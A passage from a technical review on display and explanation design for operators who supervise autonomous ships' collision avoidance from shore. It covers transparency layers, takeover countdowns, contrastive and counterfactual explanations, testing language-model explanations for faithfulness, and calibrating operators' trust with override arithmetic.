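Showing the plan first and the inputs last can hide errors. If the sensors miss a yacht, the error is in the inputs, which the operator would open last, and the plan will still look sensible. An operator who sees a sensible plan first may also look for reasons to agree with it. The minimum display should therefore keep one line of sensor status, so that the operator can see a failed camera without asking for details.

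The screen should also show how the ship is executing the plan, even if execution involves no further reasoning. If the ship should be turning to 030° but its heading is still 000° half a minute later, the steering may be broken even though the plan is fine. Showing the planned and actual headings side by side would reveal the mismatch.

Either the operator or the software also has to decide when each layer opens. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains, and when, to avoid overload. But an operator under pressure relies on finding things where they were last time. It seems better to give every layer a fixed place and let the operator open it, at least until someone shows that software can judge workload reliably in a working ROC.

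### What two experiments found

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested the layers with 34 navigators, who interpreted the displays of a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

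Situation awareness rose with transparency without an increase in mental workload. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness (understanding).

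The exception is the best argument for the analysis layer, because the layer helped most where the traffic was hardest to understand. However, in the scenarios van de Merwe and colleagues prepared for the experiment, "complex" meant only that obstacles limited the avoiding manoeuvre. Own ship was never in direct conflict with two ships at once, which is the kind of encounter that confused the students.

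The effect of slower comprehension depends on what the ship does while the operator reads. If the reasoning takes ten extra seconds to read and the ship waits for approval before it turns, the passing distance shrinks by about 23 metres, which is 1 per cent of the distance in open water and 5 per cent in the fjord. If the ship turns on time without waiting for approval, the delay does not reduce the passing distance, but it leaves the operator less time to object.

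Results from research outside shipping are mixed. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found no consistent effect on workload. In one of the experiments it covered, people looked at the display for longer when it had more symbols, and in another, extra text seems to have raised workload.

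*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports a less encouraging result from a series of experiments on plant control. Transparency helped when the automation ran individual components, but not when it took over whole procedures. A collision avoidance system resembles the second kind. The result with 34 navigators should carry more weight because it is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single experiment.

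In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested layers made of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulator to ask participants about the traffic. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness (foresight), but the layers did not raise awareness at every level, and participants tended towards passive decisions.

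These findings conflict less than they appear to because the two studies, though Van de Merwe worked on both, mostly measured different things. Navigators who only interpret a display have little opportunity to be passive, so the first experiment could hardly have detected the problem. Preference is also a separate measure, since people can like a display that does not help them. The findings do conflict on whether more transparency raises awareness generally. This may be because the layers differed. A simulation of the future could help people foresee the outcome while drawing their attention away from where the ships are now.

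Operators are right not to intervene when the ship's plan is good. In *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen lists refraining from intervention "when necessary" among the findings, along with better performance and better level 3 awareness. The danger is that operators also leave bad plans alone, and only counting interventions on good and bad plans separately can show whether they do. There is a slight sign of this danger in the 2023 experiment, where four of the eight plans shown to students were deliberately weak, yet two of the seven students said that no suggestion had been misleading. None of the weak plans would have caused a collision, so they may have been hard to fault.

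### Porathe's display for a late arrival

An earlier version of Porathe's alarm screen with the countdown dial, the "quickly getting into the loop" display, opens automatically when the ship's software requests help. It is meant to show the situation at a glance, show the software's interpretation of it and planned action, and give the operator simple ways to override the software. It covers decisions one to ten minutes ahead. Porathe leaves split-second decisions to the software.

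Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, works through an example. A give-way vessel approaches from port and has not turned. The text on the screen has three parts:

- the problem, with the figures for the encounter
- the rule that applies, here the part of Rule 17 that allows a stand-on vessel to act when the other does not
- the action the ship will take in 36 seconds, with a button to carry it out immediately

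An eye-shaped symbol shows whether it is day or night and how good the visibility is. The restricted-visibility version means that Rule 19 applies, so an operator switching from a ship in sunshine does not apply the wrong rules.

The 36 seconds in Porathe's example is probably too short. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on automated inland vessels, which suggest that operators need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. That would leave at most 16 seconds for judgement. The paper also cites a study by Veitch and colleagues, in which how well operators took over depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds. In open water the software can usually predict the encounter many minutes ahead, so the display could open much earlier.

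Porathe wants the software always to have a plan, and even to begin carrying it out while the operator catches up, so the ship acts even if nobody responds. Porathe cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the automation suddenly handed control to pilots who did not understand what was happening. The near-grounding of the Viking Sky shows the opposite danger. Its engines shut down automatically to prevent damage, and Porathe suggests that running them for another 30 to 40 minutes, even at the risk of ruining them, would have been better than risking the lives aboard. A countdown that the operator can cancel addresses both dangers, because the machine keeps control until a person chooses otherwise.

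Porathe's earlier sketch also puts a certainty index of "98" beside the chosen track. Pharmer and colleagues tested a similar idea on a simplified collision avoidance task, with an aid that recommended the wrong turn in 4 of 32 cases. Showing the aid's confidence brought no benefit. Participants followed its advice more often and kept safer distances when the instructions explained beforehand which factors it used. However, that comparison was with an earlier study whose aid did not account for the collision rules, so the better aid may explain part of the improvement. The participants in the experiment with the fuller instructions were also psychology students, not navigators. Even so, a designer has little reason to add the number, and explaining the planner's priorities in training adds no work for the operator during an encounter.

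Like Yang's queue, the display covers only problems the software has recognised. Porathe developed the concept at a desk, without interviewing users, and the 2022 paper leaves testing to future studies.

### Running the plan forward

All seven students in the 2023 experiment asked for a way to fast-forward the traffic and see how the manoeuvre would end. They also proposed two windows, one showing the planned manoeuvre and one showing what would happen if the ship took no action.

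At 60 times normal speed, the 14 minutes of the crossing encounter take 14 seconds to play. An operator can spare 14 seconds with two minutes left, but not with 36 seconds left. A still picture of the closest approach would be faster to read. With the planned turn, it would show the target 0.9 miles away, 60° to port of the bow, with own ship passing astern. The other window would show the two ships in the same place. The animation could remain available for encounters with several ships, where one picture is not enough.

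Forward simulation can also show the operator a manoeuvre before the ship would otherwise propose it, giving them time to think about it. The software in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* moves own ship and the other vessels five seconds ahead in simulation, runs the planner again, and repeats this until the planner first proposes leaving the route or the prediction becomes too unreliable. To find a turn two minutes away, it runs the planner about 24 times.

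This worked on a simulated 8-metre boat that turns quickly, with the other vessels' positions known exactly. The prediction would have a shorter useful range on a loaded cargo ship or with an uncertain radar track. A preview also depends on the other navigator doing what the software predicts. A smooth animation of a successful pass could encourage the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed. The designer should show the main assumption under the picture, for example "assumes target 1 holds 270°".

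Porathe also suggests running an exact copy of the ship's software ashore, on the same data as the original. If the link to the ship dropped, the copy would simulate what happened next from the last known situation, showing the operator what the ship was probably doing. The copy would soon diverge from the ship, which would still be receiving fresh radar data, so the screen should mark the picture as simulated and show the time since the last real data.

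### Approving a plan, or stopping it

A ship can wait for the operator to approve each manoeuvre, or it can proceed unless the operator objects. The supervisors in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* approve the plan or take over the vessel. In Porathe's design and in the students' simulator, the ship carries out its plan unless someone intervenes.

Waiting for approval is dangerous when time is short. If an operator in the fjord takes a minute to approve the 30° turn, the passing distance falls from about 480 to 340 metres. It would be sensible to let the ship make ordinary turns that comply with the rules unless the operator objects, as with the veto on Yang's ferry departures, and to require approval for exceptional manoeuvres, such as crossing ahead of another vessel. The ship still needs a safe default in case nobody answers a request for approval.

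The screen has to clearly distinguish "Will turn in 2:00 unless stopped" from "Waiting for approval", because the two messages call for opposite responses. An operator who confuses them may just watch while the ship waits for permission. The display should also keep the approved voyage plan visible and draw the avoiding manoeuvre as a temporary branch that rejoins it. *Foundation models on the bridge*, which follows the draft of the MASS Code, similarly separates emergency manoeuvres from the voyage plan. The manoeuvres are short, come from a set of options approved in advance, and never change the plan.

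Two deadlines matter to an operator who doubts the plan: the start of the planned turn and the last moment at which a different manoeuvre would still work. If the company's limit is 0.75 miles and it accepts turns of up to 60°, own ship has to turn before the range falls to 1.5 miles, in almost nine minutes. An operator who cancels the planned turn just before it begins still has nearly seven minutes to arrange another. Knowing this might make operators more willing to object. In the fjord, where the limit is a quarter of a mile, the second deadline comes after only 1 minute 46 seconds.

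Both countdowns should allow for the delay in the link between the ship and the ROC. If data takes 5 seconds to reach the ROC and a command takes 5 seconds to return, an operator who sees 36 seconds on a countdown has 26 seconds to send a command.

Cancelling an avoidance turn leaves the ship on a collision course, so the operator needs more than a "Cancel" button. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, argue that alternative decisions should be easy to carry out. In Porathe's sketch they are, because the operator clicks another track and the ship follows it. An interface that offers only approval or takeover is cruder, because an operator who wants to turn a minute earlier has to steer the ship.

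### A plan that keeps changing

The planner in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* predicts the result of each of a set of fixed changes to course and speed, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty score. The ship follows that change for five seconds, and then the planner starts again. At 12 knots the ship travels 31 metres in that time, so only the next 31 metres of the line on the chart are settled, and the rest is a forecast of what the ship would do if nothing changed.

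Drawing every new result would make the line flicker, because a change of 1° in the planned course moves the end of an 18-minute track by about 100 metres. Two of the planner's seven cost terms penalise changes from the previous course and speed, which steadies the plan but cannot stop it from switching when two options score almost equally. The planner could propose a turn to starboard in one result, a reduction in speed in the next, and then the turn again.

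The display could smooth out small changes to the plan and announce important ones. If the ship now plans to pass on a different side, give way instead of standing on, or turn more than 30 seconds earlier or later, the display should show a short message and keep a faint copy of the old track for a few seconds. It should also report repeated changes, with a message such as "Plan changed 4 times in 2 minutes", because smoothing would otherwise hide a useful warning that the software is having difficulty with the encounter.

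An approval must also remain valid when the plan changes slightly. If the operator approves a 30° turn and the planner's next run produces 31°, there is no need to ask again, but the approval should lapse if the new plan crosses ahead of the target. One solution is for the operator to approve a range, such as a turn of 25° to 35° to starboard that begins within 30 seconds of the stated time and passes astern of the target by at least 0.75 miles. Anything outside that range returns to the operator as a new plan.

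### Showing where the plan stops being reliable

A plan depends on assumptions, some of which are easy to display. In the crossing encounter, the planned turn keeps the ships 0.75 miles apart as long as the target does not steer more than about 5° south of west once own ship has turned. The display could mark that limit on the target's predicted track, so the operator can see the target approaching it before the plan fails.

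The operator should also know what the planner leaves out. The trials in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* had no grounding hazards, and a planner that considers only traffic may draw a track across a shoal with no sign of danger. The display should label such a track "Depth not checked" until the depth has been checked.

The most important limitation of these planners is that they choose the best-scoring option, so they always produce an answer, even when every option is bad. If own ship has not turned after two minutes in the fjord, a 60° turn passes only 0.22 miles from the target, inside the quarter-mile limit. The planner may still select that turn, and an ordinary display would draw it like any other. The screen should show "No manoeuvre keeps 0.25 miles; best available 0.22" and raise an alarm as soon as the software predicts this, while slowing down or calling the other ship may still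 help.

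## Explaining why the ship chose that manoeuvre

An explanation tells the operator why the ship will follow the displayed plan and not another. In the crossing encounter, the planned track shows a 30° turn to starboard, but not why the software rejected a turn to port or a reduction in speed. The analysis layer lists the targets and limits the software took into account, but the operator still has to work out which of them determined the choice.

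Operators most need to know why the ship chose a manoeuvre when the plan surprises them, because they then have a minute or two to judge whether the software has detected something they missed or has made an error.

### Comparing the plan with an alternative

Someone who asks "Why starboard?" usually means "Why starboard and not port?" A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the chosen manoeuvre, which researchers call the fact, with an alternative, the foil. It can be short because it leaves out everything the two have in common.

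*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* builds such explanations from the scores of a common type of collision avoidance planner. In a situation *S*, the planner gives each possible path τ several separate costs *f* and picks the path τ* with the lowest total:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\ \sum_{f} f(S,\tau)$$

The seven costs cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, a related "transition" cost, deviation from the planned course and speed, and change from the previous course and speed. The method takes a foil τ′, collects the costs on which the chosen path does better into a set *F*<sub>exp</sub>, and names the one with the greatest improvement:

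$$f_{\mathrm{exp}} = \arg\min_{f \in F_{\mathrm{exp}}}\ \big[f(S,\tau^*) - f(S,\tau')\big]$$

The "min" is correct, although it looks like a mistake in a formula for the greatest improvement. The chosen path's cost comes first in the subtraction, so every difference in the set is negative and the lowest one is the largest improvement.

Navigators cannot interpret a raw cost, so a text template replaces it with a familiar measure. The template expresses collision risk as CPA, COLREGs compliance as a rule number, and deviation as a difference in course or speed. The paper does not seem to give an equivalent for the penalties on changing from the previous course and speed, although these could determine which of two otherwise equal manoeuvres the ship chooses.

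The display compares the plan with two foils: the original route, and the path the planner ranks best among those with a feature a navigator might ask about, such as a port turn or a lower speed. The researchers picked this feature by hand for each scenario. Both foils come from the planner's fixed set of course and speed changes, so the display can't explain to an operator why the ship didn't slow down first and turn later.

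### A rule or a distance

Suppose the planner scores three options in the crossing encounter as follows. The collision cost depends only on CPA, and the speed and transition costs are zero for all three.

| Cost | 30° to starboard | 30° to port | Hold course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| COLREGs compliance | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Deviation from planned course | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Change from previous course | 5 | 5 | 0 |
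| **Total** | **35** | **75** | **140** |

The starboard and port turns have the same collision risk, because both pass 1.04 nautical miles from the target. The whole difference of 40 comes from the COLREGs cost, so the explanation has to cite the rule, not the distance.

Compared with the original route, the largest improvement is an 80-point reduction in collision risk, so the explanation gives the distance, "CPA 1.0 mile instead of 0". The same turn has two correct explanations because they answer different questions.

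A rule number alone would be too vague, because two manoeuvres can break the same rule in different ways. Holding course breaks Rule 15 because own ship fails to keep out of the way, and turning to port breaks it because own ship crosses ahead. A slightly longer message, such as "A port turn would cross ahead of target 1 (Rule 15)", shows which reason applies.

Naming only the largest gain also leaves out the disadvantages of the chosen path. Suppose the operator asks about a 40° turn to starboard, which would pass 1.37 miles from the target. The planner scores it at 14 for collision risk, 15 for deviation and 7 for change of course, a total of 36, compared with 35 for the chosen 30° turn. The explanation would be that the 30° turn stays 10° closer to the planned course. It would omit that the 30° turn passes a third of a mile closer to the target and that its total was better by only one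 point.

An operator who doubts the radar's estimate of the target's course would probably prefer the wider turn, which leaves more room for error. The display should therefore show the largest loss beside the largest gain, as in "10° closer to planned course, but 0.3 miles closer to target 1".

### What four officers made of it

The researchers tried the method on four mariners who held or had held management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route in calm weather and accepted or declined the planner's proposal. They could pause and rewind, so the study did not test how fast they reacted.

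All four officers accepted the plan in both encounters with a single ship. In the third scenario, own ship met two vessels head-on, and three of the four declined the plan. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break a COLREGs rule. The one officer who accepted said comparing the alternatives had helped. In the fourth scenario, own ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another, and one officer declined.

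An explanation succeeds if it lets an officer see what the planner ignores and reject the plan for that reason, so the three refusals do not show that the explanations failed. The planner assigns no cost to breaking an agreement made over the radio, so no comparison of its costs could have answered the officers' objection.

On scales from 0 to 10, the officers gave positive ratings to the explanations in general and to having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision, perhaps because the display lacked the radar plotting, electronic chart and live video that navigators normally have. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first scenario because the track was clear enough, while another expected them to shorten reaction times when several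 ships were involved.

Interviewing four officers can reveal missing information and show that some navigators want to compare manoeuvres, but it cannot show how common any response is. If three out of four decline a plan, the true share among similar officers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations improved the officers' decisions. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* leaves that question open and warns that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty.

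Three officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and they disagreed about when explanations should appear. This suggests putting a "Why not…?" button beside the plan, with a short list of alternatives such as "port", "wider turn" and "hold course". Operators surprised by the plan could then ask for an explanation, and others would have no extra text to read. One officer would leave speed reductions off the list because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision, but that may be wrong for a fjord, where slowing down can be the only option left.

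### Whether the stated reason is the real one

User ratings cannot show whether an explanation is true. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of explanations in self-driving cars, with a median of 40 participants per study. Explanations significantly improved understanding in every case where it was measured, and usually raised trust, though not always significantly. But people can understand a false explanation as easily as a true one, and a fluent false explanation may lead an operator to accept a bad plan.

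An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reason for the decision. The contrastive method is likely to be faithful because it uses the same costs as the planner. A designer can check an explanation by setting the cost it names to zero and comparing the options again. Without the COLREGs cost, the port and starboard turns tie at 35, so that cost determined the choice between them.

Compared with holding the original course, the starboard turn still wins without the collision cost, with a total of 15 against 40. It also wins without the COLREGs cost, with 35 against 100. Holding course wins only if both costs are zero. "CPA 1.0 mile instead of 0" is therefore the largest reason for the turn but not a necessary one, since the rule would have been enough by itself. An operator who concludes that the ship would have held its course if the CPA had been acceptable may be wrong.

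An explanation can also be faithful when the plan is dangerous. If the sensors have missed the yacht and the planner turns towards it because of Rule 15, an explanation that cites Rule 15 is still accurate.

### Controllers that learn to steer

Some collision avoidance systems do not calculate a list of penalties for comparing manoeuvres. Those based on deep reinforcement learning, for example, use a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good results. The network turns traffic data directly into a rudder angle, using many thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning to a navigator.

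In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained a system with two networks, an actor that sets the rudder and a critic that estimates the total future reward of each action (its Q-value). They split the critic into one part for reaching the next waypoint and another that scores each nearby ship separately, so a display can show which ships the critic rates as dangerous.

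They then subtracted the Q-value of steering straight ahead from that of the chosen rudder angle, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, 0). This is a contrastive explanation whose foil is always "no rudder". By this measure, own ship in one simulated encounter turned right at 600 seconds to avoid a collision and left at 750 seconds to head for its waypoint.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that these readings may not reflect how the system actually chooses a manoeuvre, because the critic trains the actor but does not choose the rudder angle after training. They therefore added attention weights to the actor, which set how much each ship contributes to its decision. The weights add up to 1, so a harmless ship can receive nearly all the attention when nothing else matters. To correct for this, they multiplied each weight by the critic's danger score.

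The two methods agreed at around 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds, so at least one of them was probably misleading for part of the encounter. Yoshioka and Hashimoto leave further evaluation with experts to future work. Experienced navigators could judge which explanation sounds like good seamanship, but not which one matches how the network chose the manoeuvre.

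Even if this system made the correct turn in the crossing encounter, a display could not truthfully give Rule 15 as the reason, only as the rule that applied. The system's rewards covered danger and progress towards the waypoint, not compliance with the COLREGs. The zone it learned to keep clear extends twice as far to starboard as to port, which may produce some behaviour that resembles following the rules.

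Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, built a simpler model to imitate a neural network that docks a vessel in a simulated Trondheim harbour. The model is a tree that sorts situations into as many as 312 groups by position, speed and nearby obstacles. Each group has a linear equation that predicts the thruster settings and shows how much each input contributed. For operators, they condensed eight inputs into four: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

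The best tree's predictions were off by only about 1 to 2 per cent of each thruster's range on average. But when the tree controlled the vessel, it docked less reliably than the network, because small errors can add up. Gjærum and colleagues note that the explanations would be guaranteed to be correct only if the tree replaced the network. The explanations also leave out the questions that led to each group, so if the tree changes equations because the quay is now close, the quay may not appear among the reasons. The operator display had not been tested with users.

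A counterfactual explanation avoids the imitation problem if the designer tests it on the real controller. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) starts from the standard definition, the smallest change in the input that would change the decision. In the crossing encounter, if the controller turns only when the CPA is below 1 mile, the explanation might be "Own ship would hold course if target 1 steered 299° instead of 270°". The designer can test this by setting the target's course to 299° and checking whether the controller holds own ship's course.

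A steering system has a continuous range of outputs, so the smallest change might only turn a 30° manoeuvre into a 29° one. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) addresses this by searching for changes that would make the controller choose an action within a stated range. The change must also be possible at sea. "If target 1 made 60 knots" may be mathematically correct, but it does not help an operator watching a cargo ship.

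### Answers from language models

Language models can explain a manoeuvre in ordinary words and take follow-up questions, which fixed templates cannot do. The idea of talking to a remote vehicle's software predates these models. *MIRIAM* (2018) combined a chatbot with a control display for uncrewed vehicles. Newer models give much more fluent answers, which makes wrong ones harder to notice.

Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, tested a prototype in a ship simulator. It was meant to let other ships and shore stations ask an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions, which would save the operator some radio calls. The answers were coherent, but the results indicated that people would find the system less trustworthy than a human officer, partly because its speech was flat and unnatural. A more serious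 cause was that some of its answers were wrong, because the prototype had no connection to an autonomy system. Without that connection, it could give a plausible reason for a turn but not one based on how the ship had chosen it.

SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) reports sea trials near Plymouth and Portsmouth of a spoken interface from the company Marine AI. The system uses a language model and is meant to let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships as a human operator would. A false answer over the radio is worse than one on the operator's screen, because another ship's navigator may act on it.

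Even a language model that helps steer the ship may not be able to explain the whole manoeuvre. *CORALL* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, 2026) gives a language model the range, bearing, CPA, TCPA and a risk score for each target. The model returns the applicable rule, an action and an explanation. Only the action affects the steering, and it sets only the direction of the turn (port, starboard or neither). A separate calculation sets the size of the turn, so the model's explanation cannot account for why the ship turned 30° and not 20°.

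The explanation can even describe a turn that the ship is not making. With the settings Agyei and colleagues publish, the steering calculation gives no weight to targets more than half a nautical mile away. In the crossing encounter, the model could return "turn to starboard" at 4 miles with a sound account of Rule 15, even though own ship would hold its course for another 12 minutes. A maker would presumably change these settings for a larger ship, but the display should still compare the explanation with the actual heading.

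*Foundation models on the bridge* shows that a model can describe a scene well and still choose a poor path. Its model takes a camera image, picks one of several numbered paths and gives a short reason. Across 40 harbour scenes, the best score for understanding the scene and its implications was 0.87 out of 1, as graded by another language model, but the best path selector chose a path that people found acceptable in only 68 per cent of scenes. The two figures measure different things, but an operator who reads a correct description of a diver's flag should not assume that the chosen path keeps clear of the diver.

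In the trial on the water, the model took about 30 seconds to produce its choice and reason. That would use up most of the 36-second countdown in Porathe's example. Operators in the five sessions preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted the hazard marked in the camera view.

Other systems produce text that resembles an explanation but describes a ship's movements without giving their cause. *AIS-LLM* (2025) predicts ships' movements and describes them in sentences, for example that a vessel is heading south-east on a stable path towards its destination. This summary may be useful, but it contains no stated cause to check for faithfulness.

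### Testing a reason before showing it

Most of the other methods have a test equivalent to setting a cost to zero, in which the tester changes something the explanation relies on and watches how the controller responds. A conversational interface that only answers questions doesn't make steering decisions, so the tester instead asks it a question with a false premise and judges the reply.

| Source of the explanation | Test | Sign of a false reason |
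|---|---|---|
| Critic or attention scores | Delete the ship with the highest score from the input | The rudder angle stays the same |
| Imitating tree | Change the input that the tree ranks highest | The network responds differently from the tree |
| Conversational interface | Ask why the ship is turning to port when it is turning to starboard | It supplies a reason |
| Language model that also picks the action | Mask the flag in the image, or move the target to the other side | The action stays the same |

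Some of these tests need little enough computation to run at sea. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's actor accepts any number of ships, so with six ships nearby, deleting each in turn takes six extra runs of a fairly small network. They rejected general methods of this kind as too slow for real-time use because they require a great many changes to the input, but this objection hardly applies to six deletions every five seconds. Tests on language models take longer, so the maker should run them ashore on a large set of recorded encounters.

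The tests can give misleading results when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Deleting one of two dangerous ships may leave the rudder unchanged because the other ship requires the same turn. The tester then has to delete each ship separately and both together, just as the comparison with the original route required setting two costs to zero.

If the reasons given for a controller's actions are wrong too often, the display can still show the operator facts about the encounter that are calculated separately from the controller. For example, it can show "Rule 15 applies: own ship gives way", which the operator can check against the chart. It should show "Turning because of Rule 15" only when the maker has evidence that the rule caused the software to make the turn.

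## Matching the operator's trust to the system's reliability

Whether an operator accepts a plan depends partly on how much they trust the software. Operators who trust it too much can accept a bad plan even when its explanation is accurate, and those who trust it too little override good manoeuvres.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 work on automation gives the usual definition of trust: the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Here the agent is the collision avoidance system. Reliance is what the person does, such as letting the ship carry out its plan. An operator who is busy with another ship may rely on a system they distrust.

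Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual performance. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways calibration can fail. Overtrust leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system when they should not, and undertrust leads to disuse, in which they reject help they should accept.

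An operator's overall trust in a system is a poor guide to how far to rely on it in a single encounter. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, divide trust into three layers: a person's general tendency to trust machines, what they have learned from using this one, and the situation, including its difficulty and risk. Suppose a ship's software proposes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 50 are bad enough that the operator should stop them. In clear weather 18 of 900 are bad, and in fog 32 of 100. An operator who expects one bad manoeuvre in 20 is right on average but expects far too few in fog. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how closely trust follows such differences.

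### Why the measures disagree

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Ranjan and colleagues found several established ones in research on self-driving cars. The Muir scale covers six qualities, such as competence and predictability, and mostly captures overall trust. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving also measures the risk a person perceives in the situation. A company that wants to know how much its operators trust the ship in fog should use a situational scale like this straight after an encounter in fog.

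*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes calibration as relying on the agent when it is correct and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Override rates alone cannot measure this. If two operators each override 50 of 1,000 manoeuvres, one may have stopped all 50 bad plans and the other 50 good ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know beforehand which plans are bad.

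Gaze and timing are harder to interpret. An operator may look at a plan for a long time because they distrust it or because the screen is confusing. In one driving study that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed, people monitored the drive less when the car gave explanations, and the researchers took less monitoring as a sign of more trust. In an ROC, the same change could mean that the operator has stopped checking. An operator could also intervene late because they trusted the system, read the display slowly or returned late from dealing with another ship.

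Pharmer and colleagues found only weak correlations between trust in an aid and compliance with it in both of their collision avoidance experiments. People followed the aid less on harder problems, where one might expect them to need it more. The aid was less reliable on those problems and people trusted it less, so they can adjust their trust to the situation to some extent.

A more direct measure is to ask operators how likely each plan is to be sound and compare their answers with the share of plans that are sound, as one would check a detector's confidence scores. If operators answer 95 per cent in fog, where only 68 of 100 plans are sound, they are overconfident by 27 percentage points.

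### What happens over a thousand manoeuvres

Suppose the operator overrides 70 per cent of bad manoeuvres (the sensitivity) and leaves 70 per cent of good ones alone (the specificity). The operator then catches 35 of the 50 bad manoeuvres and misses 15, but also overrides 285 of the 950 good ones. About 89 per cent of the 320 overrides are therefore needless.

For a share *p* of bad plans, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the needless share of overrides is

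$$\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{(1-p)(1-c)+ps}$$

This share rises as the software improves, even if the operator's skill stays the same.

| Bad plans per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good plans overridden | Needless share of overrides | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 240 | 63% | 37% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 285 | 89% | 11% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 297 | 98% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 300 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

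The last column accounts for the possibility that the operator's own manoeuvres may be bad. With 50 bad plans, the operator prevents 35 but takes over 320 times. If all bad manoeuvres are equally serious, the ship would have done better without the operator if more than 11 per cent of those 320 replacement manoeuvres are bad. With ten bad plans, the limit is 2.3 per cent. An operator who made the ship safer when the software was mediocre can therefore make it less safe once a few updates have improved the software, even if the operator behaves the same way.

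Greater trust alone doesn't solve this, because it makes operators more reluctant to override without making them better at telling good plans from bad. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, predicts how many more bad plans they would miss. If doubts about good and bad plans follow normal distributions with equal spread, an operator with the same skill who accepted 90 per cent of good plans (specificity) would override only 41 per cent of bad ones (sensitivity). With 50 bad plans in 1,000, needless overrides would fall from 285 to 95, but missed bad plans would double from 15 to 30.

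Adjusting trust to the situation works better. Suppose the operator trusts the system in clear weather, with those same figures, and is suspicious of it in fog, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 41 per cent.

| Operator's attitude | Bad plans caught | Bad plans missed | Good plans overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally cautious everywhere | 35 | 15 | 285 |
| More trusting everywhere | 20 | 30 | 95 |
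| Trusting in clear weather, suspicious in fog | 36 | 14 | 128 |

The third operator catches slightly more bad plans than the first and makes fewer than half as many needless overrides. The two are equally skilled, and the third does better only because they know where the software is weak.

Rare faults make it hard for operators to learn how reliable the system is. An operator has to see about 300 good manoeuvres in a row to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that one in 100 is bad. Overriding the system also teaches them little, because they never find out whether its original plan would have worked.

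People may also watch an unreliable system no more closely than a reliable one. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. They spread their attention almost equally across the displays, and their ability to detect failures hardly changed with reliability. They did worse under high workload, and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This suggests that a ship's operator would find it harder to notice a yacht the system has failed to detect than a false target.

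### What studies of seafarers have found

Seafarers generally have little trust in autonomous ships. In a 2018 survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, 85 per cent considered uncrewed, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety at sea. More recently, Aalberg and Kongsvik identified 12 concerns in written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Respondents doubted the technology's reliability, but many also feared losing their skills and depending on it too much. One wrote that crews were becoming lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. Evidently, people can distrust autonomous ships and still rely too heavily on the equipment they use.

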